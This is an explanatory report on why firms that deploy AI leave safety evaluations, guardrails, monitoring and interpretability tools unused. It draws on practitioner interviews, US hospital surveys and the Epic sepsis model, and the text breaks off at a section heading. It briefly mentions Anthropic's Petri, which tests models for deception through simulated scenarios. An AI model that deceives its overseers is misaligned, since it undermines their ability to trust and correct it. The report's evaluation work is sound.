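# Why firms that deploy AI leave available safety tools and evaluations unused, and what raises their use

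## The tools, the firms and the idea of absorptive capacity

AI safety tools are methods and software for finding, preventing or monitoring harmful behaviour in an AI system. Universities, government institutes and AI companies have published many of them, often for free, and anyone can browse them in lists such as the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Yet firms can leave a tool unused even when it is free, public and familiar to its intended users.

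For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people whose work included testing systems built on large language models for representational harms, meaning output that demeans a social group, shows it in a worse light or leaves it out. The interviewees knew a range of public test sets and classifiers and often wanted to use them, but no more than two of the twelve used any one tool.

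Twelve interviews from the summer of 2024 cannot show how common this is. The team cold-emailed 73 people and got one interview that way, and the people who agreed to talk had probably had more trouble than most. But half the interviewees worked at big technology companies and nearly all held research or engineering posts, so simply not knowing about the tools is an unlikely explanation.

### Deployers and developers

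A developer is an organisation that trains the underlying model. A deployer is one that uses an AI system in its own work or products, whether or not it trained the model. A hospital that uses a vendor's risk score is a deployer, and so is a bank whose chatbot runs on a rented language model.

The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" in much the same sense but contrasts it with "provider", which is a broader term than "developer" under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*. It also covers a body that has someone else develop a system and then markets it, or puts it into service, under its own name. The bank with the rented model may therefore be a provider in law even if it has never trained a model.

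A developer has the model's internals and a research staff, while a deployer has the customers, the records and the setting where the system will go wrong. For example, Anthropic launched Petri, a free set of tests, in October 2025. One model plays an auditor and puts the model under test through simulated scenarios, and another grades the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A shop that builds on Claude benefits somewhat from that work, but the scenarios don't cover its customers or refund policy.

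### Four kinds of tool

An evaluation is a structured test that scores a system's behaviour on set cases, before or after release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a free framework for writing and running such tests. The user supplies a table of prompts, each with a target answer or grading guidance. Inspect sends the prompts to the model, and a scorer compares each reply with its target, either by matching text or by having a second model grade it. The user receives a score and a log of the exchanges. In one sample case, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry, the prompt asks where she will look for it, and the target is "pantry". The Institute also offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations. A bank could instead write test cases from its own customers' questions, and hold back a release if the log showed the chatbot inventing fees. This would be a local evaluation,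 which the deployer runs on its own data and in its own setting.

Guardrails check a system's inputs or outputs while it is running and can block them. The tools that Harvey and colleagues' interviewees knew included Llama Guard, a language model from Meta trained to classify text. It takes a user's message or the system's draft reply, along with a list of forbidden categories such as violent crime, and returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the category concerned. The deployer has to decide whether to follow an "unsafe" result with, for example, a refusal, a stock reply or a transfer to a member of staff, and how many wrongly blocked messages to tolerate.

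Monitoring means recording what a system does in use and checking the record for faults. An application built on a language model can send each prompt, reply and intermediate step, with its time and cost, to Langfuse, an open-source program. Langfuse stores them in a searchable record, and staff or a grading model can attach scores. A deployer would read a sample regularly, trace complaints to the exchanges that led to them, and turn the worst exchanges into new evaluation cases.

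Interpretability tools explain a model's behaviour, sometimes by reading its internal state. SHAP, a free software library, suits models that score patients or loan applicants. Given the model, a set of background cases and the case to be explained, it calculates how much each input raised or lowered the score relative to the average. A lender that found postcodes contributed most to its refusals would have good reason to check for discrimination. Tools that read the internals of a large language model generally need the model's weights, which a deployer renting the model over the internet does not have.

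### Why the developer's own tests do not suffice

The Epic sepsis model is the usual example in medicine of why deployers should test a tool that its developer has already tested. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

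Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, according to Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who does not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics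 in time, the group an alert might have helped.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had not made a calculation error. Epic had counted as sepsis whatever hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built that way learns to predict what doctors have already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. The two figures therefore differ partly because they measure different things, and a hospital buying an early warning system needs the Michigan figure.

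The model's performance also varies by hospital. Patel and colleagues pooled the outside studies of the model and got 0.65, but the nine hospitals in one of those studies ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that researchers from three universities later found the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once. Outside studies sometimes come close to a developer's figures. Epic's index for predicting when a patient will deteriorate scored 0.79 in outside studies and 0.80 in Epic's own. A hospital that had only the vendor's documents could not tell which of the two models' figures to trust.

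Epic released an improved version of the model in 2022 that each hospital can tune on its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version at four health systems. Following Epic's advice, the researchers left out early cases with no blood count yet, which removed between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases depending on the site. Hospitals still needed to evaluate the model locally, because the score at which it caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia. A hospital that used another's cut-off could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan result, more than 100 organisations were still running the first version.

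### Absorptive capacity

Those organisations may have lacked what management researchers call absorptive capacity. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it, and apply it to commercial ends.

For example, a retailer's chatbot might keep promising refunds that the retailer does not owe. The retailer recognizes the value of Inspect when someone there hears of it and sees that it is relevant to the refund problem. It assimilates Inspect when staff learn to write test cases and read the log, and applies it when a bad score delays a release. The retailer can stall at any of these stages, and the result looks much the same from outside.

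On this account, a firm's ability to absorb new knowledge depends mostly on its prior related knowledge, which is what its people already know that lets them judge and learn something new in the same area. Cohen and Levinthal cite an experiment in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, far more effectively than beginners did. They also note that personal computers spread faster at first among people and firms with experience of larger machines. A firm therefore needs some absorptive capacity to see that it should build more. In a fast-moving field, a firm that stops investing may no longer notice signals that it should start again, a condition Cohen and Levinthal call lockout.

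Their statistical evidence came from a formal model of research spending in industry, so applying the idea to safety tools is an inference, but it yields a testable prediction. They argued that a technology built wholly into equipment spreads faster than one that requires expertise from its users. By that reasoning, a guardrail that a cloud supplier switches on by default should spread faster than an evaluation framework that requires the deployer to write the test cases.

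A firm's absorptive capacity depends on more than what its people know. *Absorptive Capacity* (van den Bosch, van Wijk and Volberda, 2003), a review of the research, sorts the causes into prior related knowledge and internal mechanisms, such as who talks to whom and where the expertise sits. Cohen and Levinthal had already argued that a firm cannot gain the capacity simply by hiring, because newcomers do not know its particular needs, routines and complementary capabilities. Anyone diagnosing a firm therefore has three limits to check: prior related knowledge, routines and complementary investments.

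The interviews by Harvey and colleagues touch on both knowledge and routines. One practitioner described running an instrument, getting a number, and then having to decide at what point the number becomes a problem. Routines are repeated ways of working that people follow without deciding each time what to do. Another interviewee's organisation had a routine from software engineering, in which a system must pass a small set of chosen test cases before release, but nobody could say which 30 cases from a large public benchmark should go into the set.

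Complementary investments are the spending on data, staff, software or reorganisation that a tool needs to be of much use. Some are small, at least for firms with technical staff. Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* (2026), the free library of ready-made tests for Inspect, requires the programming language Python, access to a model and about 100 gigabytes of disk space. A software company can easily provide these, but getting them elsewhere might take perhaps a month of requests to the IT department. Evaluating a tool locally in a hospital requires a much larger investment. Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Moving beyond the benchmarks* that it takes money, analysts and enough patients for statistically meaningful results. A single hospital may never see enough cases of a rare condition. They cite a survey in which 61% of US hospitals using predictive models checked accuracy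 locally, with well-resourced systems more likely to do so than rural ones.

### Two rival explanations, and the order of checking

The firm may have been right not to use the tool, though everything above assumes that it should. Five of the twelve practitioners told Harvey and colleagues that they had not used any public instruments because they doubted the instruments would be useful, and all twelve had rejected some as too general for their system. One examined a dataset meant to measure gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many samples merely contained gendered words. Half worried that models might have been trained on the answers to public test sets.

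These people had plenty of prior related knowledge, and that knowledge led them to say no. More absorptive capacity can reduce the use of a bad tool. A bad tool can also be widely adopted, as when hundreds of hospitals took up the sepsis model even though it worked poorly. High uptake is a sensible goal only for a tool that has passed a check in the deployer's own setting.

The other rival explanation is that a firm can understand a safety tool well but have no business reason to run it. The phrase "commercial ends" in the 1990 definition of absorptive capacity fits safety tools badly, because much of the harm they prevent would fall on customers or strangers. Four of the twelve practitioners reported weak incentives to measure representational harms, especially compared with faults in service quality.

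Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and training staff to use a tool that measures the wrong thing wastes money. The explanations that are easiest to rule out therefore come first. Asking to see the last set of results, and what anyone changed because of them, takes an afternoon and shows whether there is a problem. Trying the tool on a few dozen of the firm's own cases takes perhaps a week. A short exercise will show whether staff can read the output. Finding out where the tool would fit into existing routines requires sitting with the people who do the work, and costing the complementary investments requires examining budgets. Incentives come last because they depend on customers, insurers and regulators as well as on the firm, and because few managers will volunteer that safety testing is not worth the money.

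The explanations are ordered by cost, and the most likely one may well be among the most expensive. A firm with nothing to gain from testing will not have trained anyone to do it, so when a lack of knowledge turns up early, weak incentives can be the cause.

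## Measuring whether a firm uses a tool

Uptake is how far a firm has moved from knowing of a tool to acting on its results. A yes-or-no question measures it badly. One bank may answer yes because an engineer tried Inspect for an afternoon, while another answers no because it runs Inspect on only some of its chatbots, even though the second bank uses it much more. It helps to split uptake into steps and ask for evidence of each.

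### A scale of uptake

| Step | What has happened | Evidence that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone has heard of the tool | Without a prompt, a member of staff can describe what it does and which of the firm's systems it might suit |
| 2 | Someone has tried it | An installation, a trial account or some saved output, even on sample data |
| 3 | The firm has run it on one of its own systems | A dated result that names the system and its version |
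| 4 | The firm runs it on most of its systems | A list of every AI system in use, with a recent result beside more than half of them |
| 5 | The firm has changed a decision because of a result | A delayed release, a new alert threshold or a refused contract, with minutes or a ticket that cite the result |

For the first step, it is better to ask an open question about what people know of for checking a chatbot, because people who see a list of tool names may tick the ones that sound familiar. The second step, trying a tool, is weak evidence that a firm uses it, but it is worth recording because a firm that tried a tool and dropped it usually had a reason.

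The fourth step depends on knowing how many systems a firm has, because without that count nobody can tell whether a tool runs on most of them. Many firms may not have the count.

Only the fifth step protects anybody, and it is the easiest to miss because a long run of good results may never have changed a decision. If every system has passed, the assessor can ask what score would have stopped a release and who would have stopped it. A firm that wrote the limit down before the test can fairly claim to have reached the fifth step, while a firm that cannot name a limit is probably testing only to have results on record.

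Firms don't always reach the steps in order. A clinic that withdraws its only model after a bad test has reached the fifth step with one test. A cloud supplier that switches on a guardrail by default can put a customer at the fourth step before anyone there knows the guardrail exists. Assessors should therefore record which steps a firm has reached for each tool, and the date of each.

### The US hospital surveys

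The best figures on deployers come from American hospitals. Every year the American Hospital Association sends an information technology survey to the chief executive of each US hospital and asks that the person who knows most about the subject, typically the chief information officer, fill it in. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed two rounds of the survey for the federal office that funds it. In 2023, 2,547 non-federal acute care hospitals (58%) replied, and in 2024, 2,253 (51%) did. The analysts gave extra weight to the kinds of hospital that seldom replied, based on size, ownership, region and similar traits.

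Predictive AI here means models that sort patients or give them a risk score, such as the chance of sepsis or of a missed appointment. The share of hospitals with such models in their electronic health record system rose from 66% to 71%. Those hospitals reported whether they had evaluated all, most, some, few or none of their models on their own data, or answered "don't know". They answered separately for accuracy, bias (for instance, more false alarms for patients of one race than another) and, in 2024 only, evaluation or monitoring after launch.

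| Hospitals with predictive AI that evaluated | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| At least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| At least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| At least a few models after launch | no question | 79% |
| All or most models after launch | no question | 58% |

The share of hospitals doing any testing hardly changed, but the share testing all or most of their models rose by 8 percentage points for accuracy and 13 for bias. On the scale above, hospitals were moving from the third step to the fourth. A yes-or-no question about whether a hospital tests its models would have shown almost no change.

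These percentages leave out hospitals without predictive AI. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 71% tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 57% did so for bias, which is about 50% and 40% of all US hospitals. The same calculation for 2023 gives about 42% and 29%. Both 71% and "about half" are defensible figures for accuracy testing in 2024, but the 71% applies only to hospitals that use predictive AI.

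The improvement was also uneven, and an 8-point rise in the average can hide a large group that barely changed. Among hospitals that belong to a multi-hospital system, the share testing all or most models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76%, and for bias from 46% to 62%. Among independent hospitals, the share went from 44% to 41% for accuracy and from 30% to 31% for bias. Accuracy testing rose from 69% to 80% among customers of the leading record vendor and went from 53% to 52% among other hospitals.

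Some of these answers may also reflect a few decisions made at the headquarters of hospital chains. In 2023, 85% of for-profit hospitals reported testing all or most models for accuracy, and 85% reported doing so for bias. In 2024, both figures were 83%. Such matches would be more likely if a handful of chains each set one policy for all their hospitals than if every hospital decided for itself. If so, the survey has fewer independent observations than its 2,000 or so replies.

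### What "don't know" and "any" do to the figures

In 2024, 15% of hospitals with predictive AI answered "don't know" when asked about testing for accuracy, 21% when asked about testing for bias, and 18% when asked about monitoring. Chang and colleagues appear to have included these answers in the total, since the 82% that tested at least some models for accuracy and the 15% that didn't know leave only about 3% that tested none. For bias, about 5% tested none. Most of the hospitals that appear not to test for accuracy or bias therefore answered "don't know".

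How "don't know" answers are treated changes the result considerably. If every "don't know" on bias comes from a hospital that tests most of its models, the 57% becomes 78%. If an analyst drops the "don't knows", it becomes 72%. All three figures are arithmetically correct, but they measure different things, and readers need to know which one a headline uses.

The survey may have gone to people who didn't know whether their hospital's models had been tested. Only 55% of hospitals named a senior executive, such as the chief information officer, among those accountable for evaluating models, and 41% named IT staff. Two thirds named a special committee, and a chief information officer who doesn't sit on that committee might not know what it tested. Someone who doesn't know where a model came from is also unlikely to know who tested it. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic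 Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same two survey rounds and found that the share of hospitals unsure who had built their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8%.

The share of hospitals that check for bias also depends on whether testing a few models is enough to count. In January 2025 Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, covered a study of the 2023 survey and reported that less than half of hospitals were evaluating their predictive tools for bias. McDill (2025), writing for the lead author's university in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reported the same. The figure was 44%, which matches the share testing all or most models. For the same year, Chang and colleagues put the share testing at least a few models at 73%. Depending on which figure they see, readers could conclude that most hospitals neglect bias or that most check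 for it.

Huang and colleagues found that the hospitals that did not reply were more often small, rural and outside any hospital system, and respondents of those kinds reported less testing. Weighting corrects for these visible traits but not for enthusiasm, and a hospital that is proud of its AI committee may be more likely to return the form. If none of the 49% that did not reply in 2024 tested most of their models, the estimate would fall from 50 hospitals in 100 to roughly 26. If all of them did, it would rise to about 75. The true figure is surely much closer to 50 than to either extreme, but the response rate alone does not guarantee that.

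Huang and colleagues also warn that managers may misremember or give the answer that sounds good. Their percentages for testing are within about a point of those reported by Chang and colleagues. Because both teams used the same replies, this agreement confirms the calculations but not that the hospitals answered accurately.

### Lower shares from the same survey

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), a third analysis of the 2024 round, reports lower figures than the federal brief. For most or all of their predictive models, 65.6% of hospitals tested accuracy (71% in the federal brief), 52.9% tested for bias (57%), and 53.3% monitored the models after launch (58%).

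The two papers probably differ because they define users differently. Chang and colleagues counted 1,587 hospitals with models inside the health record system. Everson and colleagues counted 1,752 because they also included hospitals that use predictive models only outside that system, which they take as a sign of lower investment. These extra hospitals make up about a tenth of the larger group. The papers' accuracy and bias figures are consistent if only about one in six of the added hospitals tested most of its models. Different handling of blank answers could also explain part of the gap. Since two careful papers on the same survey can differ by five points, a five-point difference between two surveys may not mean much.

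Everson and colleagues mainly studied generative AI, such as software that drafts clinical notes. In 2024, 31.5% of hospitals used it within their record system and another 24.7% planned to within a year. They compared these two groups, holding other hospital characteristics constant. Hospitals that carried out all three kinds of evaluation on most of their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely to already be using generative AI than hospitals that carried out one kind.

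Everson and colleagues suggest that the thorough hospitals were more cautious and wanted better evidence. A hospital's record vendor seems to have mattered more to its adoption of generative AI than its ability to test. Among customers of Epic, the vendor whose sepsis model failed at Michigan, 49% already used generative AI, compared with 16% of customers of its rival Oracle. How quickly a firm adopts AI is therefore a poor guide to whether it uses safety tools.

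The evaluation question in these surveys covered only predictive models, so the surveys don't show how many hospitals test generative ones. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analyzed the newest official round, which 55% of hospitals answered in 2025, in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. They found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, inside or outside the record system, and 69% used predictive AI. Their results cover how many hospitals use AI, for which tasks and from which suppliers, but not how many evaluate it. Use of generative AI had more than doubled in a year, but the public figures on testing are still from 2024 and cover only predictive models.

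It is risky to compare the 2025 results with earlier ones. Richwine and colleagues reported that 57% of hospitals used predictive AI inside the record system, compared with 71% the year before. It seems unlikely that one hospital in seven removed its models. The 2025 survey asked separately about models inside and outside the record system. Richwine and colleagues also counted "don't know" answers as non-use, whereas Chang and colleagues had excluded hospitals that gave that answer from the adoption figure.

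### Teams that check by hand

The evidence outside hospitals is thinner. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task over several steps and uses other software. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with an agent in full production and six with a pilot serving real users. They also received 306 replies to an online survey and kept the 86 that described a system in production or pilot.

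Two of their figures are widely cited. The first is that 74% of deployed agents depend mainly on human evaluation. Every survey question was optional, and only 31 people answered this one, so 74% is 23 people. Respondents could tick several methods, so the figure measures how many use human checking at all, and "mainly" is the team's interpretation. In the same question, 52% ticked grading by another language model and 42% ticked fixed rules. Even if the 31 had been a random sample, the margin of error would give a range of about 57% to 86%.

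The second figure is that 75% of the teams interviewed, 15 of 20, did not use formal benchmarks, by which Pan and colleagues mean curated sets of tasks with expected outputs. Those teams relied on user feedback, on watching the system in use and on A/B tests, which give different users different versions. The other five had built their own test sets. One team built its set from scratch with answers from experts, and four used existing logs, support tickets and test cases.

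Pan and colleagues' study is more useful for the reasons it reports than for its percentages. Participants came largely from the researchers' own contacts, a Berkeley summit and course, and social media. The researchers ask readers not to treat the numbers as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. The agents also ran on 2025 models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3.

Teams seem to have fairly sensible reasons for checking by hand. Some work in regulated fields with no public data, where building a test set took months of collecting and labelling. One team tailors its product to each client, so a common test would not fit any of them. For many tasks, teams find out late whether the agent was right. A team whose agent handles insurance approvals learns of a mistake when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed. Of the surveyed agents, 68% take at most ten steps before a person steps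 in, and about half serve the firm's own employees. An engineer who reads each suggestion before acting on it can stop a bad one, and a benchmark score would add little at that moment.

A reviewer who sees one output at a time can't tell whether an agent refuses one group of customers more often than another. Nor can the reviewer tell from the current model's outputs whether the next model will be worse. Pan and colleagues found that new models did break working agents, so some teams kept old models running beside new ones. Seven of the 20 teams relied on expert review while they were still building their own test sets, so they evidently regarded it as a stopgap. Pan and colleagues list this incomplete test coverage among the recurring reliability problems.

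Hand-checking is an adequate substitute, and should count as monitoring on the scale, if the firm records the results. Some teams had a language model score its confidence in each answer, then sent experts the doubtful answers and a random sample of the confident ones. If these teams record the experts' verdicts, they can calculate an error rate and compare it from month to month. A team whose experts fix mistakes without recording them has a safeguard, but it can't tell whether the system is getting worse.

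### The trend across 161 studies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest source on change over a longer period. It reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build or manage AI in companies. Studies before 2022 repeatedly found that practitioners knew little about free toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, which check models for unfair treatment of groups. Researchers often had to introduce the tools to participants. In studies since 2023, many participants already used such tools and had adapted them to their own work.

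This matches the hospital surveys on the direction of change, and the two kinds of evidence are independent. But we cannot tell from the review how large the change was. The early and late studies questioned different people, and by 2023 many companies had created specialist jobs in the field, so researchers who recruited specialists would have met more tool users even if ordinary developers had changed nothing. One study avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners reported a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, which is a change in attitude rather than in tool use.

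The gaps that Deng and colleagues describe have also persisted. More than 120 of the studies, early and late, report that practitioners lack the expertise for the work, and more than 120 report that their companies put other AI work first. Some practitioners also misuse the tools. In one study from 2023, many ran every fairness measure a toolkit offered without understanding them, then relied on the ones they had picked to argue that the model was fair. Such a team might reach the fifth step on the scale of uptake, because the scale measures whether a firm acts on a tool's results. An assessor has to check separately whether the firm interprets those results correctly.

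Of the 161 studies behind these findings, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three observed people at work, and two ran controlled experiments. The literature therefore has plenty of evidence about what practitioners believe is holding them back, but almost none about what happens when someone removes the obstacle.

### Vendors' figures and companies' disclosures

Companies that sell safety tools also publish figures. LangChain, which sells software for building, tracing and evaluating agents, based its *State of Agent Engineering* on 1,340 replies to a public survey in late 2025. Of the respondents, 63% worked in technology and about half worked at firms with fewer than 100 people. Monitoring (also called observability) was in place for 89% of respondents, while 52% ran evaluations on test sets.

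Much of the 37-point gap between monitoring (89%) and evaluation (52%) comes from the wording. The 89% covers "some form" of monitoring, while the 52% covers only tests on prepared cases. Some of those respondents and some others, 37% in all, evaluated live traffic. Only 29.5% did no evaluation, so about 70% did some. Under the broad definitions, monitoring therefore leads by 19 points, 89% to 70%. Under the narrow ones, it leads by 10 points, since 62% could trace an agent's individual steps and 52% ran tests on prepared cases. Some gap is plausible because an evaluation takes more work to set up than monitoring does.

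LangChain and Pan and colleagues asked about much the same practice in the same year. LangChain found that 52% had prepared test cases, while Pan and colleagues found 25%. LangChain's figure is probably high because its respondents chose to answer a survey from a company that sells evaluation software. The 25% represents five teams. Neither figure is a safe basis for a claim about firms in general.

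Usage logs don't depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. *State of AI Agents*, by the data company Databricks, draws on platform usage by more than 20,000 customer organisations. It reports that companies using evaluation tools put nearly six times as many AI projects into production. Testing may give managers the confidence to launch, but it is at least as likely that firms with many projects have more reason to buy a testing tool. The logs cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also miss any customer that tests with Inspect or its own scripts, so they measure uptake of one supplier's product.

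Public disclosures, by contrast, understate use. The Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in practice* draws on what 2,972 companies have published about their use of AI. Of these companies, 72% report no assessment of AI's impact, and only 2.7% report a formal registry of their models. A company that assesses its AI carefully but publishes nothing is counted in the 72%, so the share that does no assessment must be lower, by an unknown amount.

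The registry figure bears on the fourth step. Even if the number of companies that keep a registry were ten times the number that report one, about three quarters of companies would have no formal list of their models. A manager at one of these companies who tells a survey that "most" systems go through testing is making an estimate.

### Taking the measurement in one firm

These figures are of little use for judging a particular firm, but an assessor can measure one firm's tool use more accurately. The assessor starts with a list of the AI systems the firm uses, or draws one up if none exists. Purchasing records and the IT department's software list are good places to begin.

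Suppose the list has 20 systems. The assessor picks five at random and asks for the tool's latest result on each, the date of that result, the version of the system it covers, and anything the firm changed in response. If only half of the 20 systems had results, the chance that all five would have them is under 2%, so five out of five is good evidence that the firm has reached the fourth step. If two or three of the five have results, the assessor should check the other 15.

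Choosing the system at random prevents the firm from offering its best-tested one. Asking "how many" instead of "any" produces a count. An answer of "don't know" is also informative, because a result that nobody can find within a day or two is unlikely to have influenced a decision.

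## Checking that the tool fits the firm's system and can be run there

A firm may be right to leave a safety tool unused, so an assessor should first check whether the firm could run the tool and would learn anything useful from it. If not, the firm is justified in not using it, and the assessor can then ask what the firm does instead.

### "Not useful" and "not used"

Harvey and colleagues divided the complaints of their 12 practitioners in the same way. Some instruments were "not useful" because they did not measure what the practitioner wanted or otherwise failed to meet the need. Others were "not used" because something in the organisation prevented their use, however good they were. An instrument that is useful to one team can be useless to another, so an assessor has to judge each instrument against the system it would be used on.

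The interviewers asked about seven qualities that an instrument might have or lack.

| Quality | Meaning | Part it played in the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | It measures what its users think it measures | All 12 considered it and turned down instruments without it |
| Specificity | It suits the particular system, its uses and its setting | All 12 considered it and turned down instruments without it |
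| Interpretability | People can understand the result | Usually considered only once an instrument seemed valid and specific |
| Actionability | People can act on the result | Usually considered only once an instrument seemed valid and specific |
| Reliability | Similar use gives similar results | Most wanted it but did not weigh it when choosing |
| Scalability | It copes with a growing workload | Most did not weigh it, except for checks on live systems |
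| Extensibility | Someone can adapt it to other systems | Nobody reported weighing it |

Validity and specificity decided whether an instrument was used. The low priority given to reliability is more worrying, because other researchers have shown that scores on such tests can shift with set-up details that shouldn't matter. Harvey and colleagues suspect that most instruments had already failed on validity or specificity, so nobody got as far as asking about reliability. An assessor can easily check reliability by running the test twice, with the instructions reworded the second time.

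The interviewers raised the seven qualities themselves, so the answers were likely to fit them. They also asked open questions, and participants responded with obstacles inside organisations but no eighth quality. Recruitment is a more serious limit. Nearly all the participants came through the researchers' contacts, social media and referrals, and many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements.

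The practitioners thought their problems also applied to other abstract harms, such as disinformation. One made an exception for anything directly observable, such as whether a system outputs phone numbers. The checks below take minutes for a fault of that kind.

### The right harm and the right cases

The assessor begins by defining the harm in a sentence that two colleagues would apply in the same way. For example, the assessor would write "The chatbot tells a customer that we owe a refund that our policy does not require" rather than "The chatbot gives bad advice". Seven of the 12 practitioners had encountered instruments that lacked such a definition, and without one nobody can tell how well a test measures the harm.

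Next, the firm can read perhaps 50 of the test's cases and check their answers. Six practitioners had found mislabelled cases in public datasets, and one had found a few in every public benchmark the team used. If five of the 50 answers are wrong, a perfect system would score about 90% on the test, and a firm that required 95% would reject good systems.

A sound test can still contain the wrong cases. Ten of the 12 had built their own tests, many from private data, because the public ones did not resemble their systems. One worked on a workplace product, but the available tests contained the sort of chat people have outside work. A quick check is to mix 20 benchmark cases with 20 real customer messages and ask someone who answers customers for a living to separate them. If that person can do so at a glance, the assessor should ask what gave them away. American spelling may not matter, but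 it probably does matter if the real messages run to several paragraphs and contain three questions.

The model may also have trained on the test. Developers seldom disclose their training data, but a deployer can check by rewriting 30 of the cases with new names, amounts and dates and running both versions. A much better score on the originals suggests that the model memorized them. Equal scores are weaker evidence that it did not train on the test, because a model that learned the general pattern of the questions could do well on both versions. The firm can avoid most of this problem by writing its own cases and keeping them private.

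### What score calls for action, and what action

A score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Harvey and colleagues advise test makers to publish the scores of well-known datasets and explain what a score of 0.3 or 0.8 means. If the test makers have not done this, a deployer can make its own comparison by running the test on the current version of its system, the previous version and a sample of replies its staff wrote. For example, if staff wrongly promise a refund in two conversations out of 100 and the chatbot does so in nine, a manager can decide whether that difference is acceptable.

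Five of the practitioners gave low priority to measuring a harm if they could not see in advance how to reduce it. That is understandable when time is limited, but it takes too narrow a view of the remedies. A deployer that rents its model usually cannot retrain it, but it can still stop the chatbot from answering refund questions, send them to staff, or put a guardrail between the chatbot and the customer. If managers would not take any of these steps, whatever the score, there is no point in running the test, and the real obstacle is the firm's incentives.

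### Thirty cases from a benchmark of 1,200

Suppose the retailer whose chatbot promises refunds finds a public benchmark of 1,200 customer-service conversations. Its engineers already refuse to release software that fails a short list of fixed test cases, and they want a similar list for the chatbot.

Most of the benchmark concerns flights and phone contracts. The remaining 310 conversations are about orders, returns and refunds, and an experienced member of the customer-service team can read them in a day. She discards 190 because the given answer is wrong or depends on a policy too different from the retailer's. She sorts the other 120 by the mistake each would expose and compares those mistakes with last year's complaints. Five kinds of mistake either appear in the complaints or would be serious even if they happened only once. She picks four conversations for each kind and rewrites them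 with the retailer's products, dates and rules, which also makes it harder for the model to answer from memory.

That gives 20 cases. The last ten come from the complaints and cover situations that the benchmark lacks. Each case has a written standard for passing and a consequence for failing. Each case runs ten times because a language model's replies vary.

| Case | A pass | Failures in ten runs that block the release |
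|---|---|---|
| A customer changes their mind on day 45 of a 30-day return period | The chatbot declines and gives the correct rule | Two |
| A customer reports a fault on day 45 | The chatbot offers the remedy for faulty goods, not the 30-day rule | Two |
| A customer says that a shop assistant has already promised a refund | The chatbot makes no promise and passes the case to staff | Two |
| A customer asks about an order that belongs to someone else | The chatbot reveals nothing about the order | One |

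The "must pass" rule blocks a release only when the chatbot fails the same case at least twice, because blocking on a single failure would cause too many false alarms. If the chatbot got each case wrong 1% of the time, 300 runs would produce at least one failure in about 95% of attempted releases, and the engineers would soon learn to ignore the test. The limit of two would block the same chatbot about 12% of the time, and would still catch a case that goes wrong in 30% of replies about 85% of the time. The retailer accepts more false alarms on the last row of the table because showing one customer's order to another is so serious.

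Harvey and colleagues warn that anyone who adapts a test has to check its validity again. The retailer can check the 30 cases by deleting the refund policy from the chatbot's instructions and then running them. If the chatbot still passes, the cases are too easy.

The team can use thirty hand-picked cases to check whether a change has brought back a known fault, but it would need a random sample of real conversations to estimate how often the chatbot errs with customers. The hand-picked cases also become less informative as engineers adjust the chatbot until it passes them, so the team should add cases from new complaints every few months.

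### Whether the firm can run the tool

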